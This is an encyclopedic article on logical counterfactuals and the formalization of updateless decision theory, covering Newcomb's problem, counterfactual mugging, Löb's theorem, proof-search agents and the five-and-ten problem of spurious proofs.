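# Logical Counterfactuals and the Formalization of Updateless Decision Theory

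## What would happen if a program did something it will not do

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if something logically impossible were true, such as a fixed computer program returning a different output from the one it does return. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a proposed rule of rational choice in which an agent picks the policy (the assignment of an action to every observation it might make) that looks best before it observes anything, and then sticks to that policy. UDT depends on logical counterfactuals because ranking the policies requires working out what would follow if the agent's algorithm returned each of them, and the algorithm will return only one. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, listed a theory of logical counterfactuals and a complete formal statement of UDT as open problems.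 Researchers have since tried several approaches to both, but as of late 2026 they have not agreed on a formalization.

An agent that maximizes expected utility lists its available actions, calculates the expected utility of each (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and takes the action with the highest. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers what this procedure means when the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world. Such a program will take exactly one action, but to compare that action with the others, it has to assign outcomes to actions that, given its code, it will never take.

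*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with a video game. The player is outside the game, which is a function from button presses to pictures, and can ask which presses give the best pictures. An agent that is part of its own world has no such function, and its choice is one more fact about that world.

### Two ways to fill in the missing outcomes

Philosophers have two standard ways of saying what an action "would" lead to, and they give different answers in a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what the agent will do. It put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone, and it has since left.

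Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action on which, taken as evidence, expected utility is highest. Its formula uses ordinary conditional probability, where *o* ranges over outcomes and *U* is utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So the evidential agent takes one box, and would do so with any predictor right more than 50.05% of the time.

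Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. This replaces P(*o* | *a*) with the probability that *o* would come about if the agent did *a*. Let *q* be the probability that the opaque box is full. The agent's choice has no effect on *q*, since the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, so the causal agent takes both whatever *q* is.

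Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference between two kinds of conditional with a well-known pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is clearly true, because we know Kennedy was shot and are only supposing we learned that Oswald didn't do it. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much stranger claim. To assess it, we have to imagine history as it was up to Oswald's decision, change that decision, and work out what would have followed. EDT uses the first kind of conditional and CDT the second.

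The argument for one box is that people who take one box get rich. Causal theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that the puzzle rewards irrational people. Some concede that it may be rational to train oneself beforehand to take one box, even though doing so remains irrational when the time comes. That dispute is about which answer is right, but a deterministic program has a more basic problem because neither formula reliably gives it an answer.

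EDT runs into division by zero. P(*o* | *a*) is defined as P(*o* and *a*) divided by P(*a*), so it makes sense only if P(*a*) is above zero. A program with an accurate enough description of itself assigns probability zero to every action it will not take. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the formula then gives 0/0 for those actions.

One could leave the program slightly uncertain about which action it will take, so that the conditional probabilities are defined. Soares and Fallenstein show a problem with this, using an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has faulty hardware and would pay a lot to be reset, so the best action looks bad. The probabilities are well defined, but they reflect what would make the agent take the action, and the agent needs to know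 the action's effects.

Philosophers had already argued about whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own acts. Isaac Levi holds that it cannot, while James Joyce holds that it can, and that an agent who regards herself as free need not match those probabilities to the evidence she had beforehand. Joyce's view would let a program avoid dividing by zero when conditioning on an action that its code rules out, but it does not determine the numerator. Once the program gives that action some probability, something other than its evidence about the code has to settle which outcomes accompany the action.

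CDT has no such zero. Its standard formal version uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which represent the world as nodes with arrows from causes to effects. It cuts the arrows leading into the node for the agent's action, sets that node to the action under consideration, and lets the change travel along the arrows leading out. This works whether or not the agent was ever going to take the action.

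But the procedure requires the action to be a single node, and an accurate model of a computer has a great many transistors and no such node. Someone has to choose which transistors count as the action, which gets hard when an agent runs across several machines. Replacing the transistors with one node can also lose information that matters. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat and whose actions differ in how much computation they take. The simplified graph leaves out the connection between long computations and heat. Soares and Fallenstein think a better graphical model could probably handle this case, though nobody had shown how.

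### Playing against a copy

Even with a good graph, CDT gives a questionable answer when the world contains a second instance of the agent. The clearest case is a prisoner's dilemma, played once, between two identical deterministic programs that each know they are identical. Each must cooperate or defect without any communication. The payoffs are these, with the agent's own payoff first:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
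|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The causal calculation treats the copy's move as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, the agent gets 2*p* on average by cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of *p*, so both programs defect and each gets 1.

But two of the four cells in the table can never occur. The programs are identical, so they make the same move, and the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each. The causal calculation gets its result by averaging over cases in which the same program returns two different outputs.

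Many decision theorists accept the calculation anyway. On their view, cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates but doesn't cause it to, and the agent does better by defecting whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein agree that if a programmer could alter one of the two programs after the copying, the programmer should make it defect. But a programmer writing the code that both will run should write "cooperate". The disagreement is about which of these two situations the program is in when it chooses. Its reasoning is also the copy's reasoning, which seems like a strong reason to think it is in the second.

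Cooperating can be better even if the opponent is an imperfect copy of the agent. Suppose the opponent makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move 20% of the time. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The payoffs are equal at a match rate of 75%, and cooperating is better above that. A CDT agent defects at every match rate, because its causal graph has no arrow from its own move to the opponent's.

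An agent following EDT gets the right figures in both games as long as it is unsure what it will do. Once it works out that it will defect, it again has to divide by zero. The figures came from a different procedure, which changes the output of the *program* and carries that change through to everything that depends on the program, including the opponent. This is easy when the opponent's code explicitly runs the agent's program and sometimes flips the result. It is much less clear how to apply the procedure to an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or that acts on a rough mental model of the agent without running its code.

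### Supposing a contradiction

Suppose the agent's program, whose output is written A(), returns "defect". The claim "if A() were 'cooperate', the agent would get 2" is then a logical counterfactual, which philosophers call a counterpossible and Demski and Garrabrant call a counterlogical. It differs in kind from the claim about Oswald, because we can imagine Oswald staying at home that day without contradicting arithmetic. Given the code, "A() is 'cooperate'" is false in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false, and it can't hold in any consistent history.

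The usual theory of counterfactuals therefore doesn't help here. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's analysis, "if X were the case, Y would be" is true when Y holds in the nearest possible world where X holds. If X holds in no possible world, the conditional is true by default. So "if A() were 'cooperate', the agent would get 2" and "if A() were 'cooperate', the agent would get nothing" are both true.

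Ordinary logic behaves the same way, because a contradiction implies every statement (the principle of explosion). If X and not-X are both true, then "X or Y" is true for any Y, because X is true. Since X is also false, Y must be true. For example, a program might do nothing except return "Low" in a game that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". Anyone who can read the code can prove that the program does not return "Med". It follows that if it returns "Med" the payoff is 3, and also that if it returns "Med" the payoff is 1. Both implications are valid, but neither helps decide whether "Med" would have been a better output.

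A solution would have to pick out which of these valid implications should count as consequences. Arbital writes the missing operation as a triangle, X ▷ Y, meaning roughly "Y, given the logical fact X", and says that no one has a general algorithm for it. It also notes that philosophers have often taken the causal version of this operation for granted. Soares and Fallenstein, however, are not sure that there is an answer to which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would break by returning something other than its actual output, or to what would happen to all the other statements that those laws connect.

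### What a program can prove about itself

Explosion does harm only when an agent can prove that it will not take some action. It therefore matters how much a program can prove about its own behaviour, and mathematical logic has exact results on this. Most of them concern Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the natural numbers with a few axioms for addition and multiplication plus the principle of induction.

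PA is about numbers, but formulas and proofs can be coded as numbers. "PA proves P" then becomes the claim that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists. This claim is usually written □P, and we can reason about it in PA like any other. Programs can be coded the same way, so PA can also prove statements about what a given program returns.

Everything PA proves about the numbers is true, so far as anyone can tell. One might expect PA to be able to prove this about itself, at least one statement at a time, by proving □P → P ("if PA proves P, then P") for each P. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 in answer to a question of Leon Henkin's, rules this out in nearly every interesting case:

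If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2020) uses the example 1 + 2 = 5. It would be reassuring if PA proved "if PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", which amounts to saying that PA does not prove this particular falsehood. But by Löb's theorem, if PA proved that sentence, it would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5, so if PA is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence. PA does prove the corresponding sentence for 2 + 2 = 4, because it proves 2 + 2 = 4 outright.

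The proof of Löb's theorem resembles an old joke argument. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose it is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that *if* the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. A textbook by the Open Logic Project obtains Löb's proof from this argument by replacing "true" with "provable", which removes the paradox and leaves a valid proof. Let C be any statement for which PA proves □C → C.

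1. Construct a sentence L for which PA proves that L is equivalent to "□L → C". Gödel's diagonalization lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists.
2. Suppose PA proves L. Then PA proves □L → C, which is equivalent to L. PA also proves □L, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that PA can carry out. From these two PA gets C. PA can follow this whole line of reasoning itself, so PA proves □L → □C.
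3. By assumption PA proves □C → C. Joining this to the previous step, PA proves □L → C.
4. But □L → C is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
5. Since PA proves L, it proves □L as well, and from □L and □L → C it proves C.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let C be a contradiction. Then □C → C is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, and if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove the contradiction.

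Löb's theorem matters for decision theory because an agent's action can depend on what the agent proves. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives the researcher Patrick LaVictoire's explanation that so many of the institute's papers cite the theorem because it shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. A very small example is a program that searches through all the proofs in PA, one after another, for a proof that the program itself returns 1, and returns 1 as soon as it finds one. PA can verify from the code that if such a proof exists, then the program returns 1. That statement has the form □P → P, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P, and the program finds the proof and returns 1. The same argument works if 1 is replaced by a losing move in a game, in which case PA proves that the program makes the losing move.

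## 2009–2010: choosing a policy before looking

An agent that plays against its own copy needs to know what would follow if its program returned something else. UDT grew out of a puzzle that adds a complication, because the agent has already seen something that makes the profitable choice look pointless. The puzzle comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the early discussion of UDT took place.

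Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people accurately and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. After the toss, Omega explains all of this to the agent and reports that the coin landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

Before the toss, an agent who would pay can expect 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and one who would refuse can expect $0. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. Nesov rules out the usual reasons to pay anyway. The agent had never heard of the game before the coin landed, so it could not have signed a contract that would fine it $1,000 for refusing. Omega will never come back, so paying can't build a reputation. In case readers believe that quantum events split the world into branches,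 and that another version of the agent collects the prize in one of them, Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in almost all branches.

Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay. The evidential agent's refusal is more surprising, since it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But in that problem it doesn't know what the opaque box contains, whereas here it knows that the coin landed tails, so its probability of receiving $10,000 is zero whatever it does.

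Yet both agents would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, the evidential agent agrees at any point before it learns how the coin landed, as long as it thinks its choice is correlated with Omega's prediction. The causal agent agrees only before Omega examines it, because only then can its commitment affect what Omega finds. Between the examination and the toss it refuses, even though it doesn't know how the coin will land. An agent that would commit early to one choice but make another when the time comes is dynamically inconsistent. If it could rewrite its own code, it would have a reason to remove the inconsistency.

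These verdicts assume that the agent is sure it is not a simulation run by Omega. If Omega predicts by simulating the agent, the one deciding might be the simulation, in which case paying would cause the real agent to get $10,000. Causal and evidential agents who take this possibility seriously may therefore pay too.

### The world as programs that call the agent

In August 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a rule under which the agent pays without any such suspicion. His post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, was partly a guess at what timeless decision theory was, since Eliezer Yudkowsky had discussed that theory on the forum but not yet published it.

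Dai asks the reader to take the position of an agent's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S and a string X of all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string Y. The question is what difference it makes if S returns Y on input X instead of some other string Z. Part of this is easy to work out, because any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, and one can trace the rest of that program's run to see what changes. Dai calls these changes the computational consequences of Y. Y also has logical consequences for programs that never call S. Such a program might use a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or one that gives only the first bit of S's output, so its behavior still depends on what S returns.

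Dai then treats the physical universe as another program, which contains S. Since the agent doesn't know which program it lives in, its code includes a list of programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over the ways they might run. For each candidate output, a component Dai calls the "mathematical intuition subroutine" assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of runs. The agent returns the output with the highest expected utility.

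Counterfactual mugging becomes a short program that starts with a balance of $100 and takes the coin as its input. On tails, the program calls S and subtracts $100 if S pays. On heads, it calls a prediction routine and adds $10,000 if the routine predicts that S would pay on tails. (The sides of the coin follow Nesov; Dai swaps them.) The agent gives the two runs equal weight. If the routine is perfect, paying leaves $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves $100 in both runs. Paying costs $100 in one run and can gain $10,000 in the other, so even with an imperfect routine it is better if paying raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

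Dai's agent keeps both runs at their original weights and uses its observation only to identify the input for which it is choosing an output. An agent that updated on the coin would instead drop the heads run before comparing its options.

An agent that chooses its policy in advance can still use evidence, and Dai gives an example in which it behaves just as a Bayesian would. An urn holds five red and five white balls. The agent sees them drawn one at a time and forecasts the colour of each before it appears. Its score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right colour, and it cares about its average score over every order in which the balls might come out. The forecast it makes after two red balls affects its score only in the orders that begin with two reds. Its best forecast therefore gives red a probability of 3/8, the fraction of those orders in which a red ball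 comes next, which is also what updating gives. The two kinds of agent behave differently only when something outside the observed branch depends on what the agent does inside it.

### What the intuition has to supply

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the rule, which Dai later called UDT 1, in mathematical notation. The intuition is a function M. Given an input X, an output Y and a full set of execution histories E, one for each program, M returns the probability that the programs would run in that way if the algorithm returned Y on X. The expected utility of Y is then

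EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

with the sum running over all the possible E. The definition requires only that M's values are never negative and that they add up to 1 for each X and Y. McAllister notes that Dai does not explain how the intuition works, so even the question of whether it reads the programs' source code lies outside the formalism.

If M treats Omega's prediction as varying with the agent's output, the agent pays, as above. If M instead treats the prediction as fixed, with some probability *q* of being favourable whatever the agent does, paying is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × ($100 + $10,000*q*), and refusing is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × ($100 + $10,000*q*), which is $50 more. Both functions satisfy the definition, so UDT 1 recommends paying with one and refusing with the other.

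Identifying the right function requires a theory of logical counterfactuals, which Dai's formulation does not contain. This gap matters most when Omega's routine is different code that only tends to agree with S.

Even if every decision theory has a black box, M is harder to defend than the prior probability distribution that evidential decision theory starts from and does not explain. A prior covers things that might turn out to be so, and experience can correct it. M also has to cover outputs that S will never return on a given input, and the agent will never see what follows from those. At best, the agent can learn from cases it judges to be similar, but making that judgment is part of what the intuition was supposed to do.

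Dai listed uncertainty about mathematics as an unsolved problem and described maximizing expected utility under such uncertainty as a placeholder. His other open problem was how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He also wanted the theory to apply by default to the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure physically exists. This would require the intuition to assign probabilities to claims about every part of mathematics that might depend on S. From 2010 onwards, researchers tried replacing the intuition with a search for proofs.

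### From single outputs to whole policies

In February 2010 Dai found a problem in UDT 1 that remains even if the intuition is reasonable. His example involves two copies of one agent with the same preferences. One copy receives the input "1" and the other receives "2", and each must answer A or B without communicating. If their answers differ, each copy gets $10, and if they match, neither gets anything. The possible policies and their combined payoffs are these:

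| Answer on "1" | Answer on "2" | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Under UDT 1, the copy with input "1" compares the consequences of answering A and B, which depend on how the same code answers "2". Nothing in the problem favours either letter, so the copy might reasonably assign a probability of one half to each answer to "2". Answering A and answering B are then both worth $10 in expectation. The copy has to break the tie somehow, and the other copy, which runs the same code, breaks it the same way. If they choose alphabetically, both answer A and get nothing.

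UDT 1 does succeed with some choices of M. M could be built to assume on input "1" that the other copy answers B, and on input "2" that the other copy answers A. The first copy would then answer A and the second B, collecting the $20. But whoever writes such an M has already worked out the best policy and built it into M. The definition equally allows an M that makes both copies answer A.

The problem can also arise without ties. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20. The experimenters also simulate what it would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two choices differ. The agent does best by choosing $20 in both cases. But if it thinks there is only a 30% chance that its other self chooses $20, then asking for $20 has an expected value of 0.3 × $20 = $6, and asking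 for $10 has an expected value of 0.7 × $10 = $7. So it asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, which confirms its belief that its other self would probably not choose $20.

In Dai's fix, UDT 1.1, the agent finds the policy with the best consequences out of all policies, and only then looks up what that policy prescribes for the input it received. In McAllister's version, M now takes a policy and a set of histories, and the calculation of the best policy *f*\* uses no input. In the game with two copies, two policies tie at $20, but both copies break the tie before using their inputs. They therefore choose the same policy, which tells them to give different answers.

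The wiki entry sets the new rule beside the old ones. Writing *o* for the observation, *a* for an action and π for a policy, the agent maximizes one of the following:

- EDT: the expected utility given that the agent sees *o* and does *a*
- UDT 1: the expected utility given that S returns *a* on input *o*
- UDT 1.1: the expected utility given that S implements π

The word "given" means something different in the first line than in the other two. Seeing *o* is an event in the world, while "S implements π" is a claim about what a fixed piece of code does, and it is false for every policy but one. UDT 1.1 therefore needs logical counterfactuals as much as UDT 1 did, and for far more cases. With two actions and ten possible inputs, there are 1,024 policies. If the inputs are all the ten-bit strings, there are 2^1024 policies, a number with 309 digits.

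Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory instead treats the output of the agent's computation as a node in a causal graph and sets that node, in the manner of CDT. Dai preferred something closer to EDT, and the wiki entry quotes Nate Soares recalling that Dai wanted an account based on ordinary conditioning under logical uncertainty. The theories also differ over Nesov's puzzle. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists timeless decision theory's answer as apparently undefined, although Yudkowsky has argued for paying if Omega makes the offer repeatedly.

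### Paying for nothing

Readers of Nesov's post immediately objected that the agent knows it will get nothing for its $100. The coin has already landed and the game will not be repeated, so paying cannot raise the chance of getting $10,000. Even if agreeing to pay before the toss would have made sense, nobody asked the agent to do so.

The standard reply in that discussion is to consider the case where the coin landed heads and Omega said it would have paid $10,000 if it had not predicted that the agent would refuse to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it were the sort of agent that pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, the agent has reason to want to be that sort of agent, which means paying when the coin lands tails.

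A causal theorist will reject the last step, as some do in Newcomb's problem. On this view, it would be good to have the disposition to pay, but the disposition leads to a mistake, which is paying. The philosopher David Gauthier had defended the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that if it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate, it is rational to act on it. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, published in 2010, comes closer to UDT, since it has agents act as they would have bound themselves to act given their initial beliefs. Wolfgang Spohn, whose best-known paper on the subject appeared in 2012, defends taking one box within causal decision theory by adding to the causal model the state of mind that produces the action.

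Paying looks better in a symmetric version of the mugging. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then hands over $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents who pay end up $9,900 richer for certain, and agents who refuse get nothing. This doesn't settle Nesov's original case, where the agent already knows that no money is coming. In the symmetric version, an evidential agent that expects to act the same way in both cases might also pay, because it can treat its payment as evidence that the $10,000 is coming, as in Newcomb's problem.

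Another early objection concerns the beliefs the agent uses to choose its policy. One commenter imagined a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%.

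The usual answer was that Omega is standing in front of the agent and No-mega is not, so No-mega's probability is negligible. Another commenter pointed out that an updateless agent can't use this answer, because it relies on something the agent has just observed. Defenders can say instead that No-mega was unlikely from the start, or that an equally likely being who rewards payers would cancel it out. Both defences depend on the prior, and an agent that started out giving No-mega a 40% chance would refuse to pay Omega even after meeting it. UDT 1.1 has no rule for choosing the prior, and choosing one is even harder when the coin flip is replaced by an arithmetic fact that the agent could work out.

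## 2010–2013: agents that search for proofs, and the five-and-ten problem

Dai's agent needed a "mathematical intuition" to judge what would follow from outputs the agent never returns, but Dai had no method for building one. In August 2010 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev replaced this intuition with a search for proofs in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev 2010). His world is a program, world(), that calls another program, agent(), and returns a number, the utility. The agent can read the source code of both, so nothing about the situation is uncertain. It tries to make the utility as high as possible.

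As *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) points out, such a world program takes no input, so its output is already fixed, and the agent has to discover for itself how that output depends on what it does. Slepnev's agent does this in two steps:

1. It goes through the proofs in a formal system such as PA, up to some maximum length, and collects every theorem of the form "if agent() = *a*, then world() = *u*".
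2. It finds the theorem with the largest *u* and returns the *a* in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both. The world program puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box unless agent() returns 2. It then pays out that box's contents, plus $1,000 if agent() returns 2. This code is enough to prove, without examining the code of agent(), that returning 1 implies a payout of $1,000,000 and returning 2 implies a payout of $1,000.

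Suppose the agent took both boxes anyway. It must then have acted on a theorem of the form "if agent() = 2, then world() = *u*", with *u* at least 1,000,000, because it picks the largest number it has found. Since agent() does return 2, world() must return *u* if PA proves only truths. But world() returns 1,000, so the agent takes one box. In general, the agent's action makes the condition of the theorem it acts on true.

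Slepnev argues that the agent can't refute any of its options, so explosion doesn't make the theorems about the other actions useless, even though their conditions are false. If the agent could refute an option, it could also prove that this option leads to any payoff, however large. It would then choose that option, and PA would have proved a falsehood.

The agent can also handle some of the cases that Dai left to the intuition. If the world calls a differently written program, and the agent can prove that this program always returns the same value as its own, it can work out the right consequences of its choice there too. It can't do this for an opponent that merely tends to agree with it, because it can't prove that they will make the same choice. Slepnev also warned that the method covers only counterfactuals about oneself, and that an agent reasoning this way about a different agent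 would "fail miserably".

One reader noticed a limit to the argument. If the agent proves that returning 1 implies a payoff of 5 and returning 2 implies a payoff of 1,000, it will return 2 and get 1,000. But the argument doesn't show that the agent *would* have got 5 by returning 1, except in the sense that a proof search found that theorem.

The maximum proof length is the weak point. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes it as a magic constant that nobody can derive from the world program alone. If the limit is too low, the agent misses the theorem it needs. With no limit, the agent never finishes collecting theorems, so it needs a rule for when to stop. An obvious rule is to stop once it has proved a payoff for every action, but then its choice can depend on which proofs it finds first.

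### The five-and-ten problem

An agent A() can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility U() is the amount it takes. It goes through proofs in PA one after another until it finds a sentence that assigns a payoff to each action, and then it takes the action with the higher payoff. One such sentence, which PA proves directly from the code of U, is that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10. Now consider this sentence, B:

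If A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0.

An agent that acts on a proof of B takes the $5. The worry is that PA might actually prove B, by the following reasoning:

1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof of B.
3. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5, so A() = 5.
4. The first half of B is then true, because U pays 5 to an agent that takes 5.
5. The second half is also true, because A() = 10 is false, and an implication with a false condition is true.
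6. So if PA proves B, then B.
7. PA can follow steps 1 to 6 by reading the code, so PA proves "if PA proves B, then B".
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

B ends up true, and the proof contains no error. It is spurious only in the sense that its claim about the $10 bill is true because the agent does not take the bill.

Step 2 assumes that the search reaches a proof of B before a proof of any sentence that favours the $10, and that PA can prove this from the agent's code. Retellings often leave this assumption out. It is needed because PA also proves the sensible sentence, on which the agent takes the $10. If the search reaches that proof first, the agent stops there and B is false. If the agent simply checks proofs in order of length, there is no general reason why PA could prove that a proof of B comes first.

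*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a LessWrong post, turns this into an objection. If the agent stops at the first suitable proof, step 2 fails for the reason just given. If the agent searches only for a proof of B, step 2 holds, but then its programmer has built an agent that can only take $5 or run forever, so its poor performance is unsurprising. On this view, the argument uses "the agent proves B" in two senses, that B is provable and that this particular search finds the proof.

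The objection is correct about the eight steps as people usually give them. A reply under the post argues that the problem is not specific to one algorithm. It concerns what an agent that takes $5 could have been thinking, and what an agent that takes $10 should suppose about that reasoning. The reply concedes that the breakdown is not inevitable, and that one usually has to alter an algorithm on purpose to cause it.

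### Where the problem came from

The earliest version of the problem, which involves no proof search, appeared in an August 2009 comment by the philosopher Gary Drescher on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Drescher described an agent whose actions A1, A2, A3, and so on are worth 1, 2, 3, and so on. The agent considers A7 and correctly values it at 7. Then it considers A6 and reasons: "Suppose I choose A6. I maximize utility, and I know that another action is worth 7. So A6 must be worth at least 7." Each inference is valid, but the conclusion is false, because A6 is worth 6.

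The same mistake occurs when an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It reasons that if it takes the $5, then $5 must be more than $10, because it always takes the larger amount, so it should take the $5.

Drescher thought that an agent has to set aside some of what it knows when it considers an action it won't take. It could set aside the value of A6 or the fact that it maximizes utility, and only the second option gives a sensible answer. He regarded different rules for what to set aside as different decision theories. He proposed that the agent should choose the rule too, by asking which set of retained facts leads to the best outcome. He then had to add a check that the resulting choice is consistent with everything the agent knows, because otherwise A6 could survive as a stable choice.

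A comment under the 2010 post extended the problem to agents that use probabilities. In its example, the world pays 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. An "evil" probability function gives 99% to "returning 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99% to "returning 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent doesn't return 1. So we can't identify a good mathematical intuition by checking how much probability it gives to false statements, which the commenter had once thought might work.

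Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. The name "5-and-10 problem" appears in Fallenstein's 2013 technical note *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, which links it to a comment in that 2009 thread.

### A valid proof that costs the agent five dollars

Vladimir Nesov and another LessWrong member asked for a formal example, and Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) gives one. The agent's utility is 5 if it returns 1 and 10 otherwise. The agent receives a proof as its input. If the proof is valid and shows that some action yields *u* while any other action yields at most *u*, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works out what to do on its own.

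A proof can't contain a complete description of the agent acting on that same proof, because it would have to be longer than itself. So Slepnev adds a program Q that produces the proof, and the statements refer to Q instead. Let X be the statement:

If the agent returns 1 when given Q's output, then U() = 5, and if it returns anything else, then U() ≤ 5.

Q goes through all proofs in order and returns the first proof of X. (Q and X refer to each other, which is possible by the same kind of trick that lets a program print its own source code.) If X has a proof, Q finds it, the agent checks it and returns 1, and the world pays 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its condition is false. PA can verify all of this, so PA proves that if X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes 5 even though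 10 was available.

The objection about search order doesn't apply here, since Q searches only for X. Although Q is rigged, the agent accepts any valid proof that an action is best, which seems like reasonable behaviour. Slepnev concluded that producing only valid arguments isn't enough for the mathematical intuition in UDT, because valid arguments can lead the agent to take arbitrary actions.

Slepnev also thought a bad search could arise by accident. Suppose the world runs a long, complicated computation before it pays out the 10. An ordinary proof that taking the 10 is best has to go through that computation, so it becomes very long. The spurious proof that 1 is best stays about as short as before, because it never deals with that branch of the program. If the programmer has the search start with the actions that are likely to have shorter proofs, it may settle on the spurious one. Slepnev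 presents this as a danger and does not prove it for a particular search, but it shows how a sensible design could produce the search order that the derivation needs. If the long computation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the right action because of a spurious proof.

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) gives an even simpler example for Newcomb's problem. One could list the axioms and theorems of a correct system so that the first entries are "taking one box implies $0" and "taking both implies $1,000". An agent that acts on the start of the list takes both boxes, which makes the first entry vacuously true. So the system has to be "natural" in some way as well as correct, but nobody had defined "natural".

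Commenters on the 2011 post had tried to find one. One suggestion was that a conditional "if P then Q" is silly when the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q outright. Slepnev answered that he could defeat any such test by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Another commenter proposed assuming a tiny probability that a program that acts at random has replaced the agent, so that every action has a positive probability and can be conditioned on. Slepnev replied that the copies of the agent would have to randomize together. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent takes one box only through a rare accident that the predictor's copy doesn't share, the box is empty and one-boxing looks worthless.

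Some agents that use proofs avoid this problem. Fallenstein compares Slepnev's design with an agent described by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, which takes an action only after proving that the action achieves some goal. That agent never needs a theorem about an action it doesn't take, so a vacuous implication can't mislead it. An agent that accepts any action provably yielding at least 7 avoids the problem for the same reason.

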